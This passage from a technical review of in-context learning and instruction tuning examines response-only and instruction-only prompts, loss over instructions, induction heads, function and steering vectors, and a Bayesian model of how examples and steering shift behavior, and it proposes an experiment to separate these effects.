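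Refusals depend more on pairing requests with responses than An and colleagues' summary suggests. They mixed refusals of unsafe requests into 1,000 ordinary responses and measured how often the trained models refused harmful requests from four tests. With 500 refusals and Alpaca's responses, Gemma-2-9B refused 88% of the time after training on responses alone, against 92% after training on pairs. Mistral-7B refused 49%, against 89%, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 62%, against 91%. A model can learn how refusals are worded without seeing the requests, but it has to infer which requests to refuse. The refusals in this experiment helped by mentioning what they were refusing, such as violence toward animals. The gap would probably be wider with shorter refusals that gave no reason.

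### Were the base models already trained to follow instructions?

All these results depend on what the base models learned in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues point out that some developers now add instructions with responses to the pretraining text. Web pages in that text may also contain copied chatbot conversations that developers included unintentionally. If a model has already seen thousands of such exchanges, a response-only prompt may just elicit behavior it learned from instructions and responses together.

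An and colleagues reply that their base models rarely answered properly before training, so text in their chat format can't have been common in pretraining. This argument is weak because a model could have seen many conversations in another format, and the poor baseline partly depends on decoding. The students rejected 94% of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B's replies, but the same base model scored 6.25 out of 10 on the first turn when Zhao and colleagues used a repetition penalty.

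The better evidence comes from OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data are public and whose developers did not intentionally include instruction data. After training on responses alone, it won 37% of comparisons with the pair-trained version in An and colleagues' test and 43.7% in Hewitt and colleagues'. It refused 68% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 97% after training on pairs. The main effect therefore doesn't require deliberately including instruction data in pretraining.

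Experiments on OLMo-7B can't show that a model would learn to answer requests from text without any questions and answers, but no position in this debate depends on showing that. An and colleagues suggest that base models learn how responses relate to instructions from sources such as Stack Exchange, a website where people answer each other's questions. On that view, natural examples in pretraining explain the effect, so their presence isn't a flaw in the experiment. The objection matters more for the size of the effect, since a model with more such text in pretraining should need less from its prompt.

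The response-only experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and more recent base models can be poorly suited to repeating them. The Qwen2.5 base models, for instance, already answered every bare mathematics question in Liu, Chen and colleagues' test. With such a model, responses alone, instructions alone and an empty prompt might all produce an assistant's reply, and comparing them would then reveal little about which half of an example matters.

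## Do instructions alone move a base model toward assistant behavior?

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, which compared responses alone with full pairs, also directly tests unanswered instructions. Zhao and colleagues kept the questions from their example prompts, deleted the answers, and had models respond to new requests from MT-Bench. A base model's score fell, though it should have risen if the questions alone made the model act more like an assistant. The table shows first-turn scores out of 10.

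| Base model | No examples | Three questions | Six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.52 | 5.90 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.25 | 4.48 | 5.10 |

Noise in the grading probably doesn't explain these drops. When the researchers repeated similar tests on a tuned Mistral model, the standard deviation was at most 0.17. But the test used only 80 requests and two sets of questions, and other questions could lower the scores less.

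The May 2024 version of the paper, by contrast, makes unanswered instructions look surprisingly effective. In that version, Mistral also scored 5.90 with three questions, but only 2.93 with no examples, so the questions seemed to double its score. Only the baseline differs between the versions, while the scores for three questions, mismatched answers and correct pairs are nearly identical. Better decoding settings probably explain the later version's higher baseline.

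The cause of a low score isn't clear from the score alone. The score of the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 dropped even further, from 7.92 to 4.29. Zhao and colleagues read its outputs and found that it sometimes answered every question in the prompt, including the examples, and the judge marked it down for the extra answers. On the second turn, when the conversation already contained one complete exchange, its score recovered to 6.06, compared with 7.18 without examples. A base model might fail in the same way, or it might write more questions and never answer.

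### Instructions help more when answers are present

The table shows how much adding questions changes the first-turn score in each setting, calculated from these scores and those for responses alone and for correct pairs.

| Model | Examples | Questions added to an empty prompt | Questions added to a prompt of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 3 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6 | −0.99 | +0.41 |
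| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −1.77 | +0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | −1.15 | +0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 3 | −3.63 | +0.05 |

In every row, the questions lowered the score when given alone and raised it at least slightly when followed by their answers. The search that picked three of the six examples may have inflated the gains in those rows.

The questions may not need their own answers, though. In the May 2024 version, Zhao and colleagues added unanswered questions from the OpenHermes dataset to URIAL's three question-answer pairs, and Mistral's score rose from 7.0 with URIAL alone to 7.5. When they included the OpenHermes answers too, Mistral scored lower than with URIAL alone, however many examples they used.

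This is the best evidence that unanswered instructions can improve an assistant's replies. They may have shown the model a wider range of requests, while the three pairs showed it how to reply. The OpenHermes answers may have hurt because their style differed from URIAL's. But the experiment did not control for the extra length, and a gain of half a point on 80 requests is modest. Song and colleagues had used a similar layout for judging mathematics answers and found almost no effect.

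### Does the list look like a worksheet or a conversation?

It is reasonable to expect instructions alone to help. They show that people are making requests and what the requests are about. If such requests usually come before answers in the training text, several of them in context should make an answer more likely, by the same Bayesian reasoning as in the word-list example. The model may also need little help, since An and colleagues found that base models given only a template already wrote relevant, if weaker, replies.

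The case against instructions alone having this effect is that the answers are missing. As Han points out, some web pages list related questions without answering them, and each unanswered instruction makes it more plausible that the prompt is such a page.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model considers only two kinds of document:

- In a list of prompts, an instruction is followed by another instruction 90% of the time and by an answer 10% of the time.
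- In a transcript, an answer follows 90% of the time and another instruction 10% of the time.

Suppose also that after a single instruction, the odds are 3:1 in favor of a transcript. Whenever another instruction appears where an answer could have been, the odds of a transcript shrink to a ninth (0.1/0.9). The probability that an answer comes next is

0.9 × p(transcript) + 0.1 × p(list)

The prompt can also end with a response marker, such as the heading "Answer:". If this heading is 500 times as likely to follow an instruction in a transcript as in a list, adding it multiplies the odds that the text is a transcript rather than a list by 500.

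| Unanswered instructions before the new one | Odds of transcript to list | Probability of an answer next | Probability of a transcript after adding the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3:1 | 70% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1:3 | 30% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 1:27 | 13% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 1:243 | 10% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 1:2,187 | 10% | 18.6% |

Without the marker, one unanswered instruction cuts the probability of an answer from 70% to 30%, and three cut it close to its minimum of 10%. One marker at the end offsets most of the effect of two unanswered instructions, but not of four. The last column gives the probability of a transcript. The probability of a reply could be higher, since "Answer:" makes a reply more likely in either kind of document.

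The wording of the instructions can push the odds the other way. "Turn down a dinner invitation in one sentence" sounds more like something a person would type to a chatbot than a worksheet question. If such wording is three times as likely in a transcript as in a worksheet, each unanswered instruction still cuts the odds of a transcript to a third of what they were (3 × 1/9). The wording would have to be nine times as likely to cancel the effect of the missing answer. The two cases therefore differ in whether the wording or the missing answer is stronger evidence.

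The marker's position also matters. If an empty "Answer:" follows every example instruction, the prompt looks like a blank worksheet, and the final marker is no longer good evidence that an answer comes next. Huang and colleagues improved replies by adding headings and separators to a single request, but their prompts had no unanswered examples for this formatting to counteract.

For a real model, the context could come from more than two kinds of document. The list could be a single message from someone who wants every question answered, and the tuned Mistral sometimes treated it that way. Even a model that continues the context as a transcript won't necessarily stop after one reply, because another user request usually follows.

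The OpenHermes result also conflicts with the simple calculation. The calculation gives every gap equal weight, so with ten unanswered questions followed by three answered ones, the odds would be about 1.6 million to one in favor of a list. Yet the model answered well. It may give more weight to recent text or treat the prompt as a list followed by a separate transcript.

Some evidence suggests that context can shift a model's behavior in roughly this way. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B as questions and answers. As the number of facts increased, the share of outputs in which the model identified as Hitler followed an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% at about six facts. The curve would have this shape if each fact changed the log odds by a similar amount. Because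 the questions came with answers, the experiment supports the general form of the calculation but not its predictions about unanswered instructions.

### What training on instructions adds

Ordinary instruction tuning shows a model both instructions and responses but trains it to predict only the responses. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, trained models to predict both. They minimized

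loss = −Σ log p(instruction token | earlier text) − Σ log p(response token | earlier text)

The ordinary method uses only the second sum. Their method leaves out the chat template's fixed markers, so the model isn't trained to predict where a response begins. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on the original AlpacaEval when trained with each method.

| Training data | Examples | Predicting responses only | Predicting both |
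|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.1% | 32.9% |

The win rate doubled on two datasets, but from a very low starting point. Shi and colleagues found that the method helped most when the instructions were long and the responses short, or when there were few training examples. LIMA has few examples but didn't benefit, perhaps because its responses are long. On MT-Bench, the method lowered the score for two of the seven datasets tested.

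They think the method works by reducing overfitting, the memorization of training examples. After training on LIMA, the model that predicted both instructions and responses was worse at predicting the training responses (a loss of 1.45 against 1.37) but better at predicting responses in another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). Yet its win rate didn't improve, so less overfitting doesn't necessarily make a better assistant. If their explanation is right, the instructions mainly keep the model from learning the responses too narrowly, so it gives no reason to expect instructions to help without responses.

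Other researchers agree that predicting instructions can help but disagree about when. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) varied the weight given to predicting instructions and found an effect for data with short responses. A weight between 0.01 and 0.5 worked better on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while a weight near 1 worked better on tests that require long answers.

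In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) varied the loss weights on both instructions and responses. They trained 525 models, using 35 combinations of weights for each pairing of five base models and three datasets. On the average of five benchmarks, full weight on both, as in Shi and colleagues' method, was best in only one of the 15 pairings, and training the model to predict only responses was best in none.

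The ordinary method's failure to come first in any of the 15 pairings is weak evidence against it, because there were 35 combinations. If they all worked equally well and the ranking were random, a given combination would miss first place in all 15 pairings about 65% of the time. The average gain of 6.55% over the ordinary method is also likely too high, because the researchers chose the best weights using the same benchmark scores that they report. Their data suggest that instructions should count for more when responses are long relative to them, the reverse of the earlier findings, but this correlation rests on only three datasets.

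### Training on instructions with no responses

In the same study, Chatterjee and colleagues tested the closest training counterpart to a prompt of unanswered instructions. They set the weight of the responses to zero, so the models learned only to predict the prompts. With 150,000 examples from Tülu-v2, a large and varied dataset, the models improved over their base versions on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the smaller Alpaca and LIMA datasets, they improved mainly on IFEval's exact requirements.

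This is some evidence against the idea that a base model trained only on instructions would just get better at writing instructions. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that unanswered prompts can teach instruction following. But AlpacaEval, the only benchmark where scores didn't improve, has the most open-ended requests. A model can also meet some exact requirements, such as avoiding commas, without giving a useful answer. The gain on MT-Bench with Tülu-v2 is harder to explain this way.

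The prompts may also have contained some answers. Tülu-v2 draws partly on FLAN-v2, a collection in which some prompts include solved examples. Training only on the prompts would still teach the model to predict the answers in those examples. This could help explain why Tülu-v2 worked better than the smaller datasets, although it also has many more prompts. Repeating the training without the prompts that contain solved examples would test this.

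Chatterjee and colleagues also measured how training changed the probability of the prompts and correct responses. Ordinary instruction tuning made the prompts less probable and, except in Mistral, barely changed the probability of the correct responses. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' proposal that tuning mainly suppresses continuations other than a reply.

However, Llama and Gemma models trained with the best weights assigned higher probability to prompts than before and still did better on the benchmarks. A model can therefore get better at predicting instructions without writing more of them in place of answers. The chat template probably helps by marking where the instruction ends and the response should begin, which a plain list of instructions does not do.

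### An experiment that would decide the matter

Zhao and colleagues' test leaves open whether the questions hurt because of their content, their missing answers or the extra text. A better experiment would cross instructions with responses and keep the length of the prompt constant:

| | Without responses | With responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Without instructions** | Unrelated text | Unrelated text, then responses |
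| **With instructions** | Unrelated text, then instructions | Instruction-response pairs |

The unrelated text would make all four prompts as long as the one with complete pairs. It should come before the examples, because text between two instructions could look like a bad answer. Plain encyclopedia passages would work, as long as they contain no questions or dialogue. This control matters because *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024) found that adding instructions to prompts with demonstrations raised average scores even when the instructions were random words, so a gain from real instructions might have little to do with their meaning.

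Each of the four prompts would appear once with a response marker after the new request and once without, and an empty prompt would provide a baseline for both versions. That makes ten conditions. The example instructions shouldn't have markers of their own, since empty headings would turn the prompt into a blank worksheet. The effect of instructions alone is then

score(unrelated text, then instructions) − score(unrelated text)

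and their effect alongside responses is

score(pairs) − score(unrelated text, then responses)

A single quality score would hide the difference between a bad answer and no answer, so the researchers should measure three outcomes separately:

1. Does the model answer the new request, or does it answer an earlier one, write another instruction, or do something else?
2. How good is the answer, judged without any text that follows it? The comparison should cover requests that the model answered in both conditions, because a prompt that gets answers only to easy requests would otherwise look better than it is.
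3. Does the model stop after the answer? The program must not end the output automatically when a new question begins. Han's program did this, which is sensible for a chatbot but hides whether the model would have stopped by itself.

If the missing answers are the problem, instructions without a marker should produce fewer answers than unrelated text, and adding the marker should remove most of the difference. The answers that appear should be about as good as before. If the instructions instead convey a setting in which people get help, they should work better than unrelated text even without a marker. Both effects could occur together, in which case the model would give fewer but better answers.

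The test needs more requests than MT-Bench's 80. If a model answers half of the requests, the standard error of that rate is 5.6 percentage points with 80 requests and 1.8 with AlpacaEval's 805. The test also needs many different sets of example instructions, because Llama scored 4.48 with one set and 5.10 with a larger one. It should use base models that often fail to answer a bare request.

A version without a judge would take less work. After each prompt without a marker, the researchers could compare the probability that the model gives to a suitable response with the probability it gives to another instruction, and repeat this as they add unanswered instructions one at a time. The document-type calculation predicts that another instruction will become more likely relative to a response with each addition, and that this change will then level off.

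## What do these results show about how context steers a model?

Even a clear result from that experiment would leave open how the example text changes the model's behavior. There are three main explanations:

- Recognition: the context identifies a task or setting that the model already knows from pretraining, such as sentiment labeling or a conversation with an assistant.
- Copying: the model continues the format and style of earlier outputs, such as one-word labels or friendly numbered lists.
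- Learning: the model picks up a relation between inputs and outputs from the pairs, including one it has never seen before.

The table shows what each would predict if it were the only process at work.

| Context | Recognition | Copying | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Helps if the inputs identify the right task or setting | Produces more inputs | No effect |
| Responses only | Helps if the responses reveal the setting | Helps | No effect |
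| Random labels | Helps on familiar tasks | Helps as much as correct pairs | No gain, possibly harm |
| Correct pairs | Helps until the task is clear | Helps until the format is clear | Keeps helping, even on unfamiliar tasks |

No single explanation fits all the experiments. Learning can't explain why three responses without their questions gave most of the gain from full pairs. Copying can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B did worse when each of those responses followed the wrong question, since both prompts contained the same text to copy. Recognition doesn't easily explain how models learned which of two researchers had written each private message.

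When the context contains only inputs, recognition can predict either a gain or a loss, depending on whether the list suggests a conversation or a worksheet. The lower scores with unanswered questions are therefore not evidence against recognition in general.

### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate the two by changing the labels in classification prompts. They define task recognition as using the inputs and the labels without using which label belongs to which input:

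p(y | x, input-label pairs) = p(y | x, all the inputs, all the labels)

If a model uses the examples only to recognize the task, shuffling their labels should change nothing. One experiment compared three kinds of prompts on 16 datasets. The first kind had correct labels. The second had random labels, so the model could only recognize the task. The third replaced the labels with numbers and removed any wording that named the task. The number for each label changed from prompt to prompt, so a model could learn what "0" meant only from the example pairs.

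With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same as the models grew or the number of examples rose. With eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 and OPT models (350 million parameters) beat guessing by about 10 and 5 points, respectively. With numbers as labels, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, but large ones improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT were as accurate with numbers as with correct, meaningful labels. LLaMA-65B also improved but remained less accurate with numbers.

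Model size therefore explains part of the dispute over random labels, because most of the models in the 2022 study were too small to benefit much from correct pairs. The effect of size also suggests that removing answers reduces a large model's performance more than a small model's, at least when the task is unfamiliar.

The separation isn't perfect. The random-label prompts still listed the permitted labels and used phrases such as "The sentiment is", so their results combine recognition with copying. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that learning to use numbers could be an advanced form of recognition. A model that can recognize sentiment would only have to work out which number stands for "positive". The private messages are harder to explain as recognition.

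The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition correlates with worse in-context learning.

### Induction heads

When accuracy results fit more than one explanation, looking inside the model can help distinguish them. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which each layer updates. Part of the update comes from attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens.

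Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated patterns. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head makes "sat" more likely. It works in two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it. The position of "sat" now holds the information that "cat" preceded it.
2. When the current token is "cat", the induction head finds the position that "cat" preceded, takes the token there, and raises its probability.

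The researchers identified induction heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In-context learning improved suddenly early in training, when induction heads formed. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

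*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on newer models. After their induction heads were removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that these heads match similar patterns as well as identical ones. If so, a list of unanswered questions would tend to make them steer the model toward writing another question instead of an answer, because each question in the list is followed by another.

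### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) asked in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* whether a model condenses its examples into a single hidden state. Their prompts looked like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They swapped the final input, "Corn", for an unrelated word such as "Plum", so that the hidden state couldn't depend on the real input, and saved the state at the last arrow in a middle layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the state at its arrow with the saved one.

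Across 18 simple tasks, this replacement kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of the full prompt. Without examples or the replacement, the model got only 10–20% right. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense but the vector came from the "-ing" task, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Some vectors encoded words that described the task. When the researchers converted the French-to-English vector into token probabilities, "English" was among the most likely tokens, though the word was not in the prompt. This suggests that the model recognized the task rather than copying from the prompt. However, all the answers were single tokens, so the experiment can't show whether one vector could hold the instructions for a whole reply.

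Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a related signal by testing attention heads one at a time. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from correctly paired prompts, and measured

p(correct answer | shuffled examples, head replaced) − p(correct answer | shuffled examples)

In GPT-J, a function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 10 heads with the largest effects, out of 448. These heads took most of their information from the answers in the examples. Adding the vector to the last token's hidden state made the model do the examples' task in other contexts. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only inputs that the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

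| Model | Examples | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | None | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | Shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | None | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase of the form "The word x, means", GPT-J gave the antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. The model can't simply have been copying the examples' format, because the sentence had a different format.

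According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), few attention heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, and the function-vector heads matter more for in-context learning. But heads in one group also tend to score fairly high on the measure for the other, so the two groups aren't sharply separated.

A vector that produces the right behavior may also differ from the one the prompt produces. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) treats a match between the two as a hypothesis and compares the effect of a function vector with the internal change that a correct prompt causes.

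### Label words as anchors

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves through GPT2-XL and GPT-J during classification. In the early layers, information moves to the labels in the examples from the text before them. In later layers, it moves from those labels to the last token of the prompt. When the researchers cut the labels off from earlier text in the first five layers, the models' outputs changed a lot. Cutting off other words, or cutting off the labels in the last five layers, had little effect.

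They also tested how much of the examples a model needs to keep. The table shows average accuracy on four datasets.

| Kept from the examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Hidden states of labels and formatting | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Hidden states of formatting and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, best of 20 random choices | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Only the text of labels and formatting | 38.8% | 40.8% |

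The last row is a response-only context with headings. The second row has the same words, but the model processed them with the inputs present, which made GPT-J almost 15 points more accurate. The inputs evidently help, but much of their contribution reaches the prediction through the labels that follow them. Formatting also matters, since the models tended to write common words such as "the" instead of a label when they had only the labels' hidden states.

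### What remains without outputs?

When a context contains only inputs, the model has no label positions where it can gather information about them, and its function-vector heads have no answers to use. The missing label positions may explain why real inputs paired with random words helped some models while the same inputs in a plain list did not. Each random word gives the model a position after the input where it can store a summary.

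A list of inputs may still leave a useful signal. In GPT-J, the best random choice of other words came within about three points of the labels, so those words also held much of the information. This is only weak evidence about unlabeled examples, because the choice was the best of 20 and the words came from labeled examples.

The method for finding function vectors could also miss such a signal. The correct and shuffled prompts contain the same kinds of inputs, so a head that carries only information about the inputs would produce much the same output for both. Replacing its output would change little, so the method would not select it.

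Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied prompts that described the task, such as "Map a country to its capital city", but gave no example outputs. The function vectors from these descriptions raised accuracy without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors from examples. The 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt had seven in common in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models.

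A model can therefore form a usable task signal without seeing any outputs. But a description tells the model what to do with the next input, while an unanswered example instruction asks for something else. The signal was weaker in base models. In OLMo-2, it grew stronger after supervised tuning and again after preference training. Vectors from tuned models could steer some of the corresponding base models, but had little effect on the Llama-3.2 ones.

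To find the important heads, Davidson and colleagues compared each task description with unrelated text or with instructions for a different task. They point out that an irrelevant instruction still indicates that there is some task to do, which ordinary text does not. The selected heads were similar overall, but those found using other tasks' instructions differed most from the rest. A list of unanswered example instructions might also indicate that there is a task to do, even if none of them matches the new request.

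Researchers also compute steering vectors from unanswered requests. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares three sources: a request without a response, a request with one, and a response alone. In earlier work on refusals, researchers computed the vectors from requests alone. Harmful and harmless requests can therefore be distinguished inside a model before it answers, but this evidence too concerns the request that the model is about to answer.

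### Prompts and steering as changes in belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, combines prompts and steering vectors in one formula. Each steering vector is a model's average hidden state on texts that show the target behavior minus its average on contrasting texts. Multiplying this vector by a chosen strength m and adding it at one layer pushes the model toward the target behavior.

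Their formula gives the log odds that the model will behave in a certain way, such as answering as a psychopath would:

log odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

The starting value b reflects how likely the behavior is without steering or examples, and N is the number of examples. The constants a and γ set how strongly steering and examples, respectively, affect the behavior. If α is above zero, each new example adds less than the one before. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior and examples add evidence.

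Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The table shows the probability of the behavior with no steering and with steering that adds 2 to the log odds.

| Examples | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |

With steering, reaching 50% takes 4 examples instead of 16. A small change in the steering or the number of examples can have a large effect near this midpoint and almost none near the ends of the range.

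The researchers tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples from each of five personas. Every example asked whether the model would say a certain statement and gave the persona's yes-or-no answer. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The fit was about as good for two other small models and for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The correlation was slightly lower, at 0.96, for sentiment labels with changed meanings.

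The formula's close fit is better evidence for the shape of the curves than for the explanation behind them. The formula has four adjustable constants for each set of curves, and the predictions were for new steering strengths, not new behaviors. Because the effects of steering and examples add together, the data also can't distinguish a change in the prior from a fixed amount of extra evidence.

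The formula fails when steering is too strong, and the models then answer yes or no at random. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts. More importantly for unanswered instructions, all the models were instruction-tuned, and the evidence term counts only labels, so an example without a label would add no evidence, even if its wording suggested a persona. The broader Bayesian theory of in-context learning does let inputs count as evidence, so this last limit is specific to the formula.

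*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(α × M). Here α is now the steering strength, and M measures how much more typical the token is of the target texts than of the contrasting ones. This has the same form as Hewitt and colleagues' handwritten rules, which made a base model answer requests by adjusting token probabilities. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures a prompt's effect as the difference between the model's hidden states with and without the prompt. That effect can vary from one response token to the next, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

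### How all three can be true

The explanations are easier to combine if one splits the probability of a correct answer into two factors:

p(correct answer) = p(right kind of answer) × p(correct answer | right kind of answer)

The right kind of answer is any permitted label in sentiment labeling, and a reply instead of another question for an assistant. Copying can raise the first factor, learning can raise the second, and recognition can raise both.

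Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found separate attention heads for the two factors. In Llama-3-8B, removing the 3% of heads that most strongly favored the whole set of permitted labels cut the share of outputs that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the 3% that best distinguished the correct label from the others lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of permitted labels by only about 10%. The researchers call the first group task recognition heads, although favoring the labels in the prompt is closer to copying in the sense used here. Most of the strongest induction heads also rank high in this first group.

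Scrambling the letters in the example inputs left nothing to learn from the pairs. Removing the heads that pick the correct label then made almost no difference, but removing the label-set heads still did great harm. So the two groups of heads can work independently.

Other results show which process matters in a particular case. The animal classifier that put much of its probability on "foo" and "bar" was copying, since those words don't name animals. The antonym vector worked in a new sentence format, which points to recognition. Learning is the best explanation when correct pairs help with a relation the model can't have known. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) suggests how to look for the difference between recognition and learning inside a model. When a transformer retrieves a known task, its hidden state is a mixture of the vectors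 for tasks it has learned, but learning a new task can require a hidden state outside the space those vectors span.

For assistant-like behavior, the first factor probably has the most room to improve, because base models can usually match responses to instructions but often continue with something else. Example responses raise this factor directly. Unanswered instructions can lower it while raising the second factor, which would explain why unanswered questions hurt on their own but helped Mistral when three answered questions followed them.
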